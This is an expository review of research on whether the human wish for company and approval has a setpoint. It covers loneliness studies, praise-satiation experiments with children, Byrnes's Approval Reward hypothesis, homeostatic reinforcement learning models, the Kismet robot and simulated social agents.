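A plateau in well-being would not show that people stop seeking contact. Someone who spends ten hours a day with others may be no happier than someone who spends seven, but still accept every invitation. She may think another party will make her happier, fear missing something or go out of habit. Ren and colleagues leave open whether people seek more company than they need, and whether the same curve applies to "likes" on social media, which are closer to approval than to contact.

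People can also stop wanting contact when more of it would still do them some good. A tired man may turn down a dinner he would have enjoyed. To find out when people stop wanting company, researchers would have to offer them another hour of it, ask them to give something up in return, and see when they refuse. In the diary and survey studies, people reported how they felt and, in some cases, whether they wanted to be alone, but researchers did not make them this kind of offer.

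The argument about AI depends on people ceasing to seek contact, so the curves support it only indirectly, because they measure happiness. Taken at face value, they look more like diminishing returns than a setpoint. In the diary study, for example, social well-being (feeling close to others and not lonely or annoyed with them) kept rising by 0.3 per cent for each hour of contact beyond ten.

### People who stay lonely

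A homeostatic system should correct a shortage if it can, yet some people stay lonely for years while living among potential friends. Programmes that give lonely people more opportunities to meet others help less than the comparison with hunger would suggest. Bellucci, Imada and colleagues (2025) write in *Neurocomputational mechanisms of maladaptive behaviors in loneliness* that these programmes have been only moderately effective, and that lonely people do not report feeling better with others than alone.

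The MIT experiment that isolated people for ten hours had a milder version of this problem. Nobody scored above 47 out of 80 on a loneliness questionnaire, but the lonelier participants craved company less when they saw pictures of it after isolation (r = −0.37). Their SN/VTA, the midbrain region that the team associated with craving, also responded less to the pictures (r = −0.33). The number of people participants regularly saw predicted neither result. Each correlation accounts for only 11 to 14 per cent of the differences among 40 people, so both need replication in a larger group.

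*Loneliness biases social engagement decisions* reports two preregistered online studies with a total of 6,517 participants. The researchers described social situations that varied in how rewarding, effortful and threatening they were, and asked people whether they would take part. Lonelier people were less likely to say yes, whatever the situation. They expected to feel less connected and thought rejection more likely, which partly explained the difference. The difference remained after accounting for symptoms of mental illness. However, the situations were hypothetical, and people may behave differently in real ones.

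### Less need, more fear or less reward

Lonely people may withdraw in this way because their setpoint has fallen after a long time without enough company. That would fit their weaker craving and lower interest in social situations, but it does not explain why they expect rejection. Also, if the setpoint had fallen to the amount of contact they actually get, they would no longer be lonely. If it has fallen only part of the way, something else must still be keeping them from getting the rest of the contact they want.

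Fear of rejection could be that obstacle, outweighing a need for contact that may be as strong as ever. Reissmann, Stollberg and colleagues (2021) observe in *The role of state feelings of loneliness in the situational regulation* that loneliness goes with both a need to reconnect and self-protective tendencies that could prevent contact. Bellucci and colleagues review evidence that lonely people notice social threats sooner, find it harder to look away from them and remember more negative feedback.

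They also describe a game in which an investor decides how much money to share with a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. The model that best described lonely players' behaviour includes a number, τ, for willingness to trust. It multiplies the expected return by τ and the possible loss by 1 − τ. Suppose a woman can share £10 and expects to get back half of the resulting £30. With τ at 0.5, the return counts for 7.5 and the loss for 5, so she shares. With τ at 0.3, the return counts for 4.5 and the loss for 7, so she keeps her money, even though she expects the same behaviour from her partner. Lonelier players tended to have a lower τ, which suggests that correcting their expectations might not be enough to make them trust others. Earlier work with the same game found that lonelier players' behaviour diverged more from what they expected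 of their partners.

Fear alone does not explain the results of the online choice studies. Lonelier participants thought rejection was more likely, but they were less sensitive than others to differences in threat between situations. Perhaps someone who expects rejection everywhere has little reason to distinguish a friendly gathering from a hostile one. Fear also does not easily explain the MIT results. A person who longs for company but is afraid to seek it should still crave it, unless the fear makes the pictures less appealing.

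Alternatively, some people may get less reward from company to begin with. They would make less effort to see others, lose touch with friends and eventually become lonely. This would explain why lonelier people in the choice studies distinguished less sharply between more and less rewarding situations, and why Bellucci and colleagues find that reward regions in lonely people's brains respond less to pleasant social pictures. At MIT, lonelier participants tended to have a weaker midbrain response to food after fasting, although this trend was not quite statistically significant and they craved food as much as the other participants. If the trend is real, lonely people's lower response to company may be part of a lower response to rewards in general.

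In the social homeostasis model, the quality of contact matters as well as the quantity, so someone who gets little from company can still miss it. If each conversation is worth half as much to her as to others, she may have an ordinary social life and still fall short of her setpoint. That could also be why company does not make lonely people feel better.

Fear and low reward explain more of the evidence than a lowered setpoint does, and they probably reinforce each other. Someone who expects rejection has more guarded conversations, enjoys them less and has less reason to try again. But the studies mostly measured loneliness and people's responses at about the same time, so they cannot show which came first. Years of disappointing company might dull a person's response to others as easily as a dull response might lead to loneliness. Bellucci and colleagues cite a six-month study in which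 loneliness and social anxiety each predicted the other later. A similar study could measure students' responses to social reward and threat before they leave home for university, then track who becomes lonely there and whose responses change.

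## Whether the wish for approval can be satisfied

People sometimes seem to have had enough company, either because they no longer need it or because they are tired. Whether they can also have enough praise requires separate evidence. Baumeister and Leary argued that social motives can be satiated, relying partly on a series of experiments with children that began in 1958. Psychologists gave some children plenty of attention, left others alone, and then tested how well praise worked as a reward.

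### Twenty minutes alone or twenty minutes of attention

Jacob Gewirtz and Donald Baer used a marble game with two holes. The experimenter found out which hole a child preferred, then praised the child for using the other one. The researchers measured how effective the praise was by how much the child switched.

The children in the first experiment were four and five years old. Harper's *The Effects of Different Immediate Histories of Reinforcement on Subsequent Responding* describes how the experimenter made an excuse about having to find something, left the child alone with toys for 20 minutes, and then came back for ten minutes of the game. Praise changed the children's choices more after this isolation than in a control condition where the game began straight away. In a follow-up experiment, some children instead spent the 20 minutes with the experimenter. *Social Reinforcer Effectiveness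 Under Isolation and Task Reversal Conditions* (Grimes, 1971) adds that they drew and cut things out while the adult approved and encouraged them. Praise worked best after isolation and worst after the 20 minutes of attention.

The pattern resembles hunger, but the experiments did not separate contact from approval. Isolation removed both the adult and the praise, and the attentive adult supplied both. Gewirtz, Baer and Roth also tried keeping the adult in the room but unresponsive. Sherer (1971), in *Imitation of complex social responses under conditions of prior positive social interaction*, reports that this had a similar but smaller effect than isolation. A child can therefore miss attention even when someone is there, but being left alone seems to add to the effect.

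*Differential satiation for a social reinforcing stimulus* (Landau and Gewirtz, 1967) reports the best attempt to vary praise while holding the amount of company constant. A woman spent ten minutes with each of a group of Israeli boys aged about five and a half, and said *yafeh*, Hebrew for "well done", 4, 12, 30 or 60 times in response to things the boy said. Each boy then had 75 turns at a two-choice task and heard *yafeh* after every correct choice. The more often the boys had heard the word beforehand, the less it helped them learn. Boys who had heard it 4 or 12 times learned from it, but there was no evidence that those who had heard it 30 or 60 times did.

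Every boy had the same ten minutes of company, so this result is about praise rather than company. When the boys heard "well done" every ten seconds, the highest rate, the phrase stopped working as a reward within ten minutes.

A 1991 experiment by Vollmer and Iwata, which Harper also describes, compared praise with food. Participants worked faster for either after going without it than after having it continuously. After two 15-minute sessions of continuous praise and interaction, one participant began to run away from the experimenter. This is the closest these experiments come to showing that people avoid a surplus of praise, as they would if the need for it had a setpoint. But this was only one participant, who may have been avoiding the experimenter's company rather than the praise.

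### The anxiety explanation

Richard Walters and his colleagues thought that Gewirtz and Baer had simply made children anxious. A young child left alone in an unfamiliar room may well be worried, so a friendly word from the returning adult is reassuring. On this account, anything that frightened the child would make praise more effective, and there is no need for approval that builds up over time.

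To test this, Walters and Ray varied isolation and anxiety independently. Some children walked to the testing room with a stranger, which the researchers expected to unsettle them, and others did not. Within each group, some children then spent time alone and others received attention. Isolation and the stranger both made praise more effective, and according to Sherer, anxiety was the better predictor. In a second study, teenagers who were anxious about a test were also easier to influence with praise. Walters and R. D. Parke later offered a broader theory, which Mawson discusses, that links social motivation to general arousal.

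If isolation only makes children anxious or aroused, it should also make them work harder for rewards that have nothing to do with people. *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement (1963)* compared social and nonsocial rewards in 49 first-grade boys. Only those who had been alone and then received social rewards learned which event came up more often. Endo found in 1968 that isolation increased the effect of social rewards specifically, but only in middle-class children. Boredom does not explain much either. Hill and Stevenson gave some isolated children toys, and those with nothing to do were only slightly more responsive to praise.

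Grimes divided 120 schoolgirls by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire and left half of them alone for 15 minutes. Isolation affected how quickly they learned a guessing game, but their anxiety scores did not. This is only modest evidence against Walters, because a girl who is generally calm can still be frightened during the experiment.

Lewis and Richman tested what isolated children wanted. They designed a guessing game that a child could solve only by ignoring the experimenter's praise. Children who had just had a pleasant time with the experimenter tended to look for the solution. Those who had been alone, or had had an unpleasant encounter, tended to pursue the praise even though it led them to the wrong answer. General arousal would not obviously produce that difference.

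So anxiety is probably not the whole explanation, but the timing is strange for a need. Lewis found that praise became more effective after 3 minutes alone and after 12, but not after 6 or 9. A need that grows with deprivation should not disappear at 6 minutes and return at 12. Three minutes is also a very short time to run low on company or praise. By contrast, in the mice that reacted most strongly to isolation, the social rebound was still growing after several hours.

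### Tired of praise, or of the person giving it

A large lunch makes food less appealing whoever cooked it, but the effect of having had a lot of praise seems to depend on who gives the next praise. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect" (1972)*, Elisha Babad had an adult say "good" to third-graders either 2 or 16 times during a ten-minute task. The children then took a learning test with "good" as the reward, given by either the same adult or a stranger. The difference between children who had heard "good" 2 times and those who had heard it 16 times was much smaller when a stranger gave the test.

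A second experiment, *Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (1973), is even harder to reconcile with a need that fills up. Before the task, the researchers told some of the 74 children that their adult often said "good", and others that the adult rarely said it. This information was enough to produce the effect, apart from how much praise the children actually received. If children had a need for praise that fills up, being told that an adult often gives praise should not satisfy it.

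Babad and Weisz then replaced the praise in the final test with plastic tokens for some of the children (*Effects of social satiation on efficacy of social and nonsocial reinforcers*, 1976). The tokens also worked less well after 20 compliments than after 2, although the children had not yet received any tokens. Earlier studies had found no such effect on nonsocial rewards, but in those studies a machine dispensed the rewards. Babad and Weisz concluded that the children were satiated with the experimenter, not with the word of praise.

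Their explanation is that children judge how much an adult's approval means. A pupil learns very little about whether she has done well from one more "good" if her teacher says it every ten seconds, but she learns a lot if the teacher says it only twice in a lesson. Landau and Gewirtz's results fit this explanation as well as they fit satiation, because the boys who heard *yafeh* 60 times had good reason to think it was easy to earn.

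The difference affects how much approval a person will seek in total. Once a need for approval has been met, compliments from anyone should lose their appeal. But if one person's compliments have merely become uninformative, somebody who wants more approval can seek it from someone else.

Satiation should also wear off with time, but one experiment found the reverse. Ishiguro (1975), in *"Deprivation and Satiation Effects" of a Social Reinforcer*, praised boys of about six 1, 4 or 16 times, then waited one or eight minutes before testing them. More praise led to worse learning only after the eight-minute wait. With only four boys in each group, this may be chance. In a follow-up with ten boys in each group, every boy was praised 16 times while sorting cards, then went eight minutes without praise. Half spent those minutes looking at picture books and half kept sorting. The boys with the books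 learned better afterwards, despite the same praise and the same wait. Perhaps the boys who kept sorting had noticed that praise no longer followed the same work.

Other studies found that friendly attention can make later praise more effective. In an experiment that Sherer reviews, Berkowitz, Butterfield and Zigler found that praise worked best either right after a pleasant encounter or about a week after an unpleasant one. Both results are hard to explain if a pleasant encounter satisfies the need for approval and an unpleasant one leaves it unmet. A child may value praise more from an adult she has come to like, but also tire of an adult who praises everything. Sherer's own study of 42 girls compared consistent friendliness with friendliness that the adult later withdrew, and found no significant difference in how much the girls imitated the adult.

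### Acceptance in adults

*Satiated With Belongingness?* (DeWall, Baumeister and Vohs, 2008) reports seven experiments that tested satiation in adults. In the first, participants took a personality test and received a made-up forecast, assigned at random, that either their lives would be full of warm relationships or they would end up alone. They then played Operation, a board game in which players remove plastic organs from a patient without touching the sides. The researchers told half of them that the game revealed traits good for relationships.

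Across the experiments, people whom the researchers had led to expect rejection usually performed badly. They recovered when they thought the task measured their ability to get along with others, but not when it was presented as a measure of good health. People who expected acceptance performed relatively poorly when the task supposedly measured social appeal, but did well again when the researchers offered them money. They could still make the effort but had stopped making it for the sake of acceptance. Overconfidence did not explain the result.

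This is better evidence of "enough" than the experiments with children, because the same people would still work for something else. But there is a simpler explanation. Somebody who has just learned from a personality test that she will always have close friends gains little from a second test of whether people will like her, even though her wish for acceptance may be as strong as before. The forecast also promised friends for life, which is far more than a compliment. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer participants praise from new people, which they might enjoy even if they had no doubts about their social appeal.

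DeWall and colleagues cite a related finding about moral reputation. People who had already shown that they were not prejudiced later made less effort to appear unprejudiced. None of these experiments shows how long the effect lasts.

### Byrnes's Approval Reward

In 2025, Steven Byrnes proposed a more general hypothesis, that people want approval because the human brain has an innate reward he calls Approval Reward. It is positive when another person feels good about us or what we are doing, and negative when they feel bad about either. The effect is strongest when that person is a friend or someone we admire, and weak when they are an enemy or someone we consider unimportant.

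He attributes Approval Reward to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that also produces compassion and spite. He thinks loneliness comes from a separate circuit, and cites the Harvard mouse experiments as evidence. If he is right, a person could have a setpoint for company but none for approval.

Byrnes derives three kinds of behaviour from Approval Reward. People seek credit and avoid blame, which can mean helping a friend or hiding a mistake from her. They seek prestige, because others feel good around someone who is generally liked and admired. And they follow norms, especially those of people they look up to. For example, a 13-year-old copies the clothes of 17-year-olds and ignores those of 40-year-olds. Byrnes thinks even people who pride themselves on defying convention are usually following the norms of some other group.

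Byrnes holds that imagining a friend's approval produces a fainter version of the reward of actual approval, and that this fainter reward is easy to get and immediate. He thinks this becomes a habit, and that a typical person might do it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. He says that when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he has a strong urge to reread it, and he suspects that he is imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

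Most of this is conjecture. People seek credit, admiration and acceptance, but many theories would predict that. Byrnes says that nobody has yet found the neurons his account requires, which would class another person as friend or enemy. The figure of 10,000 is a guess about events that people mostly don't notice. He also uses the theory to explain sociopaths, who he thinks have very weak Approval Reward because their bodies react less strongly to other people. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he adds that such people may still seek dominance, which he traces mainly to a different drive. This explanation fits his theory, but he proposed it after the fact.

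Byrnes suggests that the "friend" and "enemy" neurons in his circuit inhibit each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. But this comparison is only about how the brain classes another person. His account includes no target level of approval.

The guess that people imagine approval 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds over 16 waking hours, is also hard to reconcile with rapid satiation. In Landau and Gewirtz's experiment, spoken praise lost its effect within ten minutes, even though it came less often than that. If imagined approval wore out as quickly, nobody could keep up the habit all day. It might last because each instance is so faint, or because people imagine many different admirers. Either way, it does not seem to satisfy the wish for approval. Isolated mice that ran through furry tunnels sought less contact afterwards, whereas in Byrnes's example a real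 compliment left him wanting more.

### Prestige and rank

Status raises a further difficulty because much of it is relative. A choir can praise all 40 of its singers, but only a few can be among its most admired. Suppose ten surgeons would each be content to be among the three most respected in their hospital. Seven will be dissatisfied whatever they do, and the three who are satisfied will have to keep working to stay ahead.

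All ten surgeons would strive for their whole careers and look insatiable, even though each has a definite idea of enough. Lifelong status-seeking is therefore weak evidence against a setpoint. A better test would be whether people whose standing is secure, such as holders of a lifetime honour, care less about admiration than they did before the honour. If they do, the desire for status can be satisfied. If they start competing for the next honour, either their target has risen or they never had one.

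Even with a setpoint for rank, people would keep competing, because they would stop only once they felt safe, and each person's efforts make the others less safe.

### What stops people from seeking more

A setpoint is probably not the main limit on how much approval people seek. There is evidence of satiation, but only over minutes, and much of it shows that praise from one person loses its value when that person gives too much. Except possibly for the participant who ran away, nobody in these experiments kept approval at a steady level by turning down compliments after a surplus and seeking them again after a shortage.

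Other limits on approval-seeking are easier to find. Winning approval usually takes time that a person also needs for eating, sleeping and earning a living. Approval-seeking also conflicts with other social wishes. According to Marilynn Brewer's optimal distinctiveness theory, which DeWall and colleagues discuss, people want to fit into a group but also to stand out from it, so they try less to blend in once they feel fully included. Rivals want the same admiration, and the people who give it have limited patience and may start to think less of someone who keeps asking.

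Exposure limits dishonest ways of getting approval. A man who takes credit for a colleague's work gains admiration until she tells someone, and then he may lose more than he gained. Byrnes argues that people hesitate even when they are sure nobody will find out, because they can't help imagining the disapproval. He thinks this restraint is sometimes weak, and that people who are confident of getting away with something will sometimes do it.

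These limits lie mostly in a person's circumstances, so the test that distinguishes a setpoint from a settling point also applies to approval. The test is to make approval much easier to get and see how much more of it people collect.

Powerful people offer a rough test of whether plentiful approval satisfies the wish for it, since many of those around them have reasons to please them. Byrnes observes that they often surround themselves with flatterers. He attributes this to Approval Reward in both parties, since the leader enjoys the praise and the subordinates especially want the approval of someone so important. If plentiful approval satisfied people, leaders should tire of flatterers. But Byrnes's observation is an impression of some leaders, and people who crave admiration may be more likely to seek power. A study could follow managers from before a promotion to several years after it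 to see whether they want less praise once it is plentiful.

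## Formal models of reward with and without a setpoint

Whether an agent wants less once it has plenty is easier to study in artificial agents than in people, because a designer can give one agent a need that can be satisfied and another a reward that never changes, then calculate what each will do. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) provided the mathematics for an agent with a need. Theories of homeostasis explained why a thirsty animal drinks, but not how it learns the way to a distant waterhole. Reinforcement learning explained how an agent learns to collect more reward, but took the reward as given. The paper combined the two by deriving the reward from the need, an approach called homeostatic reinforcement learning.

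### Reward as a fall in drive

In their model, the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. If *h* is the agent's level before the action and *h′* is its level afterwards, the reward is

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h′*).

The drive *D* is zero at the setpoint and grows with distance from it in either direction. Keramati and Gutkin developed the model for bodily needs such as water and warmth, and they named social rewards as a challenge for future work. Applying the model to social contact therefore assumes that social contact has a setpoint.

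Suppose an agent has a setpoint of 10 units of contact. Its drive is the square of the gap between that setpoint and its current level *h*, so *D* = (10 − *h*)², and its reward is the reduction in drive. At 6 units, its drive is 16. One more unit cuts the drive to 9, for a reward of 7. The next three units give rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and bring the agent to its setpoint. A fifth unit would raise the drive from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1. Another agent with a fixed approval reward of 1 for each compliment would get the same reward from its thousandth compliment as from its first.

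The agent with the setpoint starts with the stronger motive. At a level of 6, it would accept up to 7 units of effort for one contact, while the approval agent would never accept more than 1 unit for a compliment. With a setpoint, the strength of a motive depends on the size of the shortage, so a large shortage can produce a very strong motive.

The reward also depends on the size of each dose. If company comes only as a long party worth eight units, the agent goes from 6 to 14, which is as far from 10 as before, so the reward is zero. A ten-unit party gives a reward of −20. In earlier models, the reward was the deprivation multiplied by the amount received, so a bigger party was always better. Keramati and Gutkin point out that an experiment could distinguish the two kinds of model by offering a slightly deprived animal larger and larger rewards.

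Their full formula covers several needs by raising each gap to a power, adding the results and taking a root of the total. If the power is 4 and the root is a square root, a single need still has the drive used above, but a gap in one need now reduces the reward for meeting another. An agent that is 4 units short of contact and well fed gets a reward of 7 from its next contact. If it is also 4 units short of food, the same contact gives a reward of only about 4.3. That fits the hungry mice that ate even when there was an unfamiliar mouse to meet, and perhaps the volunteers at MIT whose midbrains responded less to pictures of company after fasting.

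### A need that returns

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the agent's level stays the same when it does nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) points out that such an agent only has to reach its setpoint once and can then do nothing forever. In the paper's own model, the level changes continuously, so the agent has to keep acting.

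Suppose one unit of contact wears off each day. An agent that ends one day at its setpoint of 10 starts the next at 9, and one unit of contact gives it a reward of 1 and returns it to 10. It seeks one unit a day for as long as it runs, or two a day if two wear off. Once it has made up its original shortage, it seeks contact only as fast as contact wears off.

The approval agent has no steady rate at which it needs reward. If compliments become ten times quicker to get, it can collect ten times as many in a day and has a reason to do so. The setpoint agent still needs only one unit of contact a day. But a steady rate can be high. If a designer made one unit wear off every minute, the setpoint agent would seek company 1,440 times a day.

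The designer also has to count losses as negative reward. Suppose the agent were rewarded for contacts but lost nothing when their effect wore off. Seeing someone every day for four days would give a reward of 1 each time, or 4 in all. Staying alone until the agent's level fell to 6 and then making four contacts together would give 16. The agent would do best by avoiding company before every meeting. Under Keramati and Gutkin's definition, the four days alone give rewards of −1, −3, −5 and −7, which cancel the 16.

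### Why the total has a limit

The same cancellation limits how much reward the agent can ever collect. Call the starting drive *D*₀, the drive after one step *D*₁, and so on up to *Dₙ*. The total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*Dₙ*₋₁ − *Dₙ*) = *D*₀ − *Dₙ*.

In this telescoping sum, every drive between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is the first drive minus the last. Since the drive cannot fall below zero, the total cannot exceed the starting drive, which is 16 in the example. The approval agent's total passes 16 with its seventeenth compliment and keeps rising.

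The setpoint agent cannot get around the limit by repeatedly losing and regaining company. In reward shaping, designers add extra rewards to guide an agent's learning, and they use similar differences between one state and the next to keep the agent from earning reward by going in circles. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin note this connection in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

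However, this total gives the agent no reason to hurry. It earns 16 if it reaches its setpoint tomorrow, and also if it gets there after ten lonely years. Keramati and Gutkin compare the problem to walking down a hill, where the net descent is the same whichever path the walker takes. Their solution is discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. They multiply the reward at each step by a further factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1. If the agent ends at its setpoint, the total becomes

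*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …).

The second bracket adds up the agent's drive over time, with later drive counting for less. The agent maximizes its reward by minimizing that sum. If γ is 0.9, making the four contacts immediately is worth about 14.7, and waiting ten steps first reduces this to about 5.1. Discounting penalizes delay without raising the limit of 16.

This proof identifies the best behaviour but does not guarantee that an agent will find it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore also simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from their setpoint and could move up or down one unit at a time. The agents did not know at first which moves were good. Over 1,500 steps their average level converged on the setpoint, and none strayed more than 61 units from it.

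Discounting also limits the approval agent's total reward. With the same γ, an endless series of compliments is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. This is less than the setpoint agent's total, but the approval agent never has a reason to stop, whereas the setpoint agent stops because its next contact would bring a negative reward.

### Which rewards make an agent stop

The table compares six rewards without discounting. "Concave" rewards have diminishing returns, and a "hard cap" gives full reward up to a fixed limit.

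| Reward | Pay for successive contacts | Limit on total reward | If contacts are free | If each contact costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1… | None | Never stops | Never stops |
| Concave, no ceiling | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5… | None | Never stops | Stops at 10 |
| Concave, with a ceiling | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16… | 2 | Never stops | Stops at 4 |
| Hard cap | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0… | 3 | After 3, no reason to continue or to stop | Stops at 3 |
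| Setpoint, no loss | 7, 5, 3, 1, −1… | 16 | Stops at 4 | Stops at 4 |
| Setpoint, one unit lost a day | 7, 5, 3, 1, then 1 for each unit lost | 16, after subtracting losses | Catches up, then seeks one a day | Catches up, then seeks one a day |

An agent with a concave reward stops seeking contact only if each contact carries a penalty, and it stops later when the penalty is smaller. A ceiling on the reward reduces this effect. If the penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the agent with a ceiling goes only from 4 contacts to 10, while the agent without one goes to 1,000. The setpoint agent still stops at 4, because a fifth contact would make it worse off even with no penalty.

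The hard cap does not reliably stop the agent from seeking more contact. After its third contact, the agent gains nothing from another, but if contact takes no effort or resources it loses nothing either, so it might continue out of habit. Only a setpoint gives it a reason to refuse, because contact beyond the setpoint lowers its reward.

Social contact often comes with approval. To explain why people overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus to the reward for each portion, however full the eater is. The same bonus can represent approval. Suppose each contact comes with a compliment that adds 4 to the reward. Successive contacts then give rewards of 11, 9, 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the agent stops at 12 units instead of 10. The bonus raises the stopping point by half its value, so even with a bonus of 100, the agent would still stop, at 60 units.

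But if the agent can get compliments without contact, it can keep collecting the bonus indefinitely without having too much company. A setpoint for company therefore limits the pursuit of approval only when approval requires company. The host who tired of her guests but not of their praise could have these two rewards, one for company with a setpoint and one for compliments without a setpoint.

### When the agent misjudges what it receives

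The limit on total reward also depends on accurate measurement. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals use taste to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce their need, since digestion is too slow to guide learning. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, although both quenched their thirst. The estimate can be wrong. Saccharin has no calories, but Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like it because its sweetness makes them expect some.

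Approval might sometimes work like saccharin, rewarding the agent without meeting its need. Suppose the agent at level 6 mistakes each compliment for a unit of contact. The first compliment gives a reward of 7, because the agent expects its level to rise to 7. But its level stays at 6, so every later compliment gives the same reward. Despite its setpoint, this agent would pursue compliments harder than the agent with the fixed approval reward, and would be no more likely to stop. If it learned that compliments leave its need unmet, they would no longer give any reward. Keramati and Gutkin accordingly restrict their result to agents whose estimates of what they will gain are right on average.

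The mice in the fur-lined tunnels are a different case, because the soft fabric reduced the need itself, at least for a while.

### Enough contact, but not enough security

An agent at its setpoint has no reason to seek more contact today, but it can still have a strong reason to keep what it has. If it lost all contact, its level would fall from 10 to 0 and its drive would rise from 0 to 100. A 1 per cent risk of this loss raises its expected drive by 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as its fourth contact lowered its drive by taking it from 9 to 10. It would therefore work as hard to remove the risk as it did to get that contact. A 10 per cent risk would raise its expected drive by 10, more than any single contact lowered it.

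These figures are for a permanent loss. If the agent could rebuild its contacts, it would earn back some of the lost reward later, or all of it if it didn't discount the future. The more an agent discounts the future, or the harder its contacts are to replace, the more it should care about protecting them.

The squared drive also makes rare large losses worse than frequent small ones, even when the average loss is the same. A 10 per cent chance of losing one unit and a 1 per cent chance of losing ten both have an average loss of a tenth of a unit. But for an agent at its setpoint, the first raises the drive by 0.1 on average and the second raises it by 1. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a similar choice between two compartments that provided the same average amount of energy, and the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

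Agents can also learn to act before any shortage appears. In one experiment, rats received a signal each day and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. By this logic, an agent that expected a week alone would start arranging company while it still had plenty. An observer could not conclude from these plans that the agent was lonely, or that it had no setpoint.

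### Kismet, a robot with a social drive

Engineers built a machine with a social setpoint well before this theory existed. Kismet, a robot head at MIT, had cameras in its eyes and movable eyebrows, ears, eyelids and mouth. Its designers wanted people to treat it as parents treat an infant, so that it could eventually learn from them. Breazeal (1998) described an early version of its motivational system, which a person tested by moving sliders on a screen, in *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using "emotions", "drives" and facial expressions*. Breazeal and Scassellati then connected the system to the cameras in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*.

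Kismet's social drive was a number between −2,000, which its designers labelled "asocial", and 2,000, which they labelled "lonely", with the acceptable range in the middle. The number drifted towards the lonely end when no face was in view. Seeing a face lowered it, and the more the face moved, the stronger the effect. Kismet could do little to change the number on its own, so it used facial expressions to get people to change their behaviour.

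In one run, Kismet began with no face in view and looked sad. When the experimenter faced it and moved her head gently, as people do in conversation, the drive returned to the acceptable range and the robot looked interested and happy. She then swayed back and forth in front of it. The drive went well past the middle towards the asocial end, and Kismet looked disgusted and then angry as well. When she turned away, it recovered, and when she stayed away for longer, it looked sad again. In a further test, prolonged overstimulation pushed the drive to its limit, and Kismet went to sleep, which blocked out further stimulation.

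Kismet therefore treated both too little and too much stimulation as errors, as the full model of social homeostasis requires. But "too much" meant too intense, not too long. A calm face kept the social drive in the acceptable range for as long as the face was present, so that drive would never have ended a pleasant conversation. A separate fatigue drive, which grew while the robot was awake, would eventually have ended it. Hall and Davis's theory of social energy gives a similar explanation for why people end an evening together.

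Kismet's face detector compared the brightness of different parts of an image, such as the forehead and the temples, and it accepted the face of a plush toy cow. The cow relieved the robot's "loneliness" just as a person did, until the experimenter turned the cow's back to the robot. The detector did not register approval, so an admiring visitor would have had the same effect as a bored one who moved in the same way.

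These tests show that the drive worked as designed. The designers had programmed both the drive and its effects on the robot's face. Kismet was not yet learning, so the tests are not evidence that an agent with a social setpoint will learn to behave moderately.

### Simulated animals that need energy and company

The need for company can also compete with the need for food. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated groups of six animals with the setpoints mentioned earlier, 0.7 for "Energy" and 0.8 for "Socialness". At each step, an animal multiplied its shortage in each need by one plus the availability of what would satisfy it, and acted on the larger result. If both levels are 0.5, the animal is 0.2 short of energy and 0.3 short of company, so with nothing in sight it is more inclined to seek company. If it can see food with an availability of 1 but no other animal, eating scores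 0.4 and company 0.3, so it eats. When its Socialness is at the setpoint of 0.8, it has no urge to touch another animal.

Khan compared animals whose setpoints stayed fixed, which he calls homeostatic, with animals that could lower their energy setpoint when food was scarce. A third version also had a social-support signal, inspired by the hormone oxytocin, that made the animals slower to become stressed and less sensitive to differences in rank. He ran each version 24 times in each of three worlds, where the food supply was constant, changed gradually or changed suddenly.

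On average, the animals with the movable energy setpoint lived about 13 per cent longer than the homeostatic animals, and those that also had the social signal lived about 29 per cent longer. The differences were larger when the food supply varied more. A fixed target can be a handicap when conditions change, because an animal that keeps looking for its usual amount of food in a famine wastes effort.

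Khan did not test whether a movable setpoint is also better for socialness, which had a setpoint of 0.8 in every version. Animals died only when their energy ran out, however lonely they were, so lifespan is a poor measure of how well they regulated their social contact. No version had an unlimited desire for company either. An animal with such a desire might have starved while grooming its companions, and comparing it with the homeostatic animals would have tested whether a social setpoint protects other needs.

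### Agents that need someone else to be well

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave agents a different social need, in which one agent's drive depends partly on another's. Their simplest experiment has a Possessor, which controls the food, and a Partner, which cannot act. Each has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at every step. The Possessor can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it to restore the Partner's. The run ends if either stays low for ten steps in a row.

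High energy corresponds to a drive of about 0.05 and low energy to a drive of about 3. In the coupled version, the Possessor's total drive is its own plus half of the Partner's. If both have low energy, eating reduces the total by about 2.9 and passing reduces it by about 1.5, so the Possessor should eat first and then share.

Yoshida and Man trained Possessors with and without this coupling, and with and without the ability to observe the Partner's energy. Over 20 runs of each version, only the coupled Possessors sustained both agents for long. Without the coupling, observing the Partner's energy made no difference.

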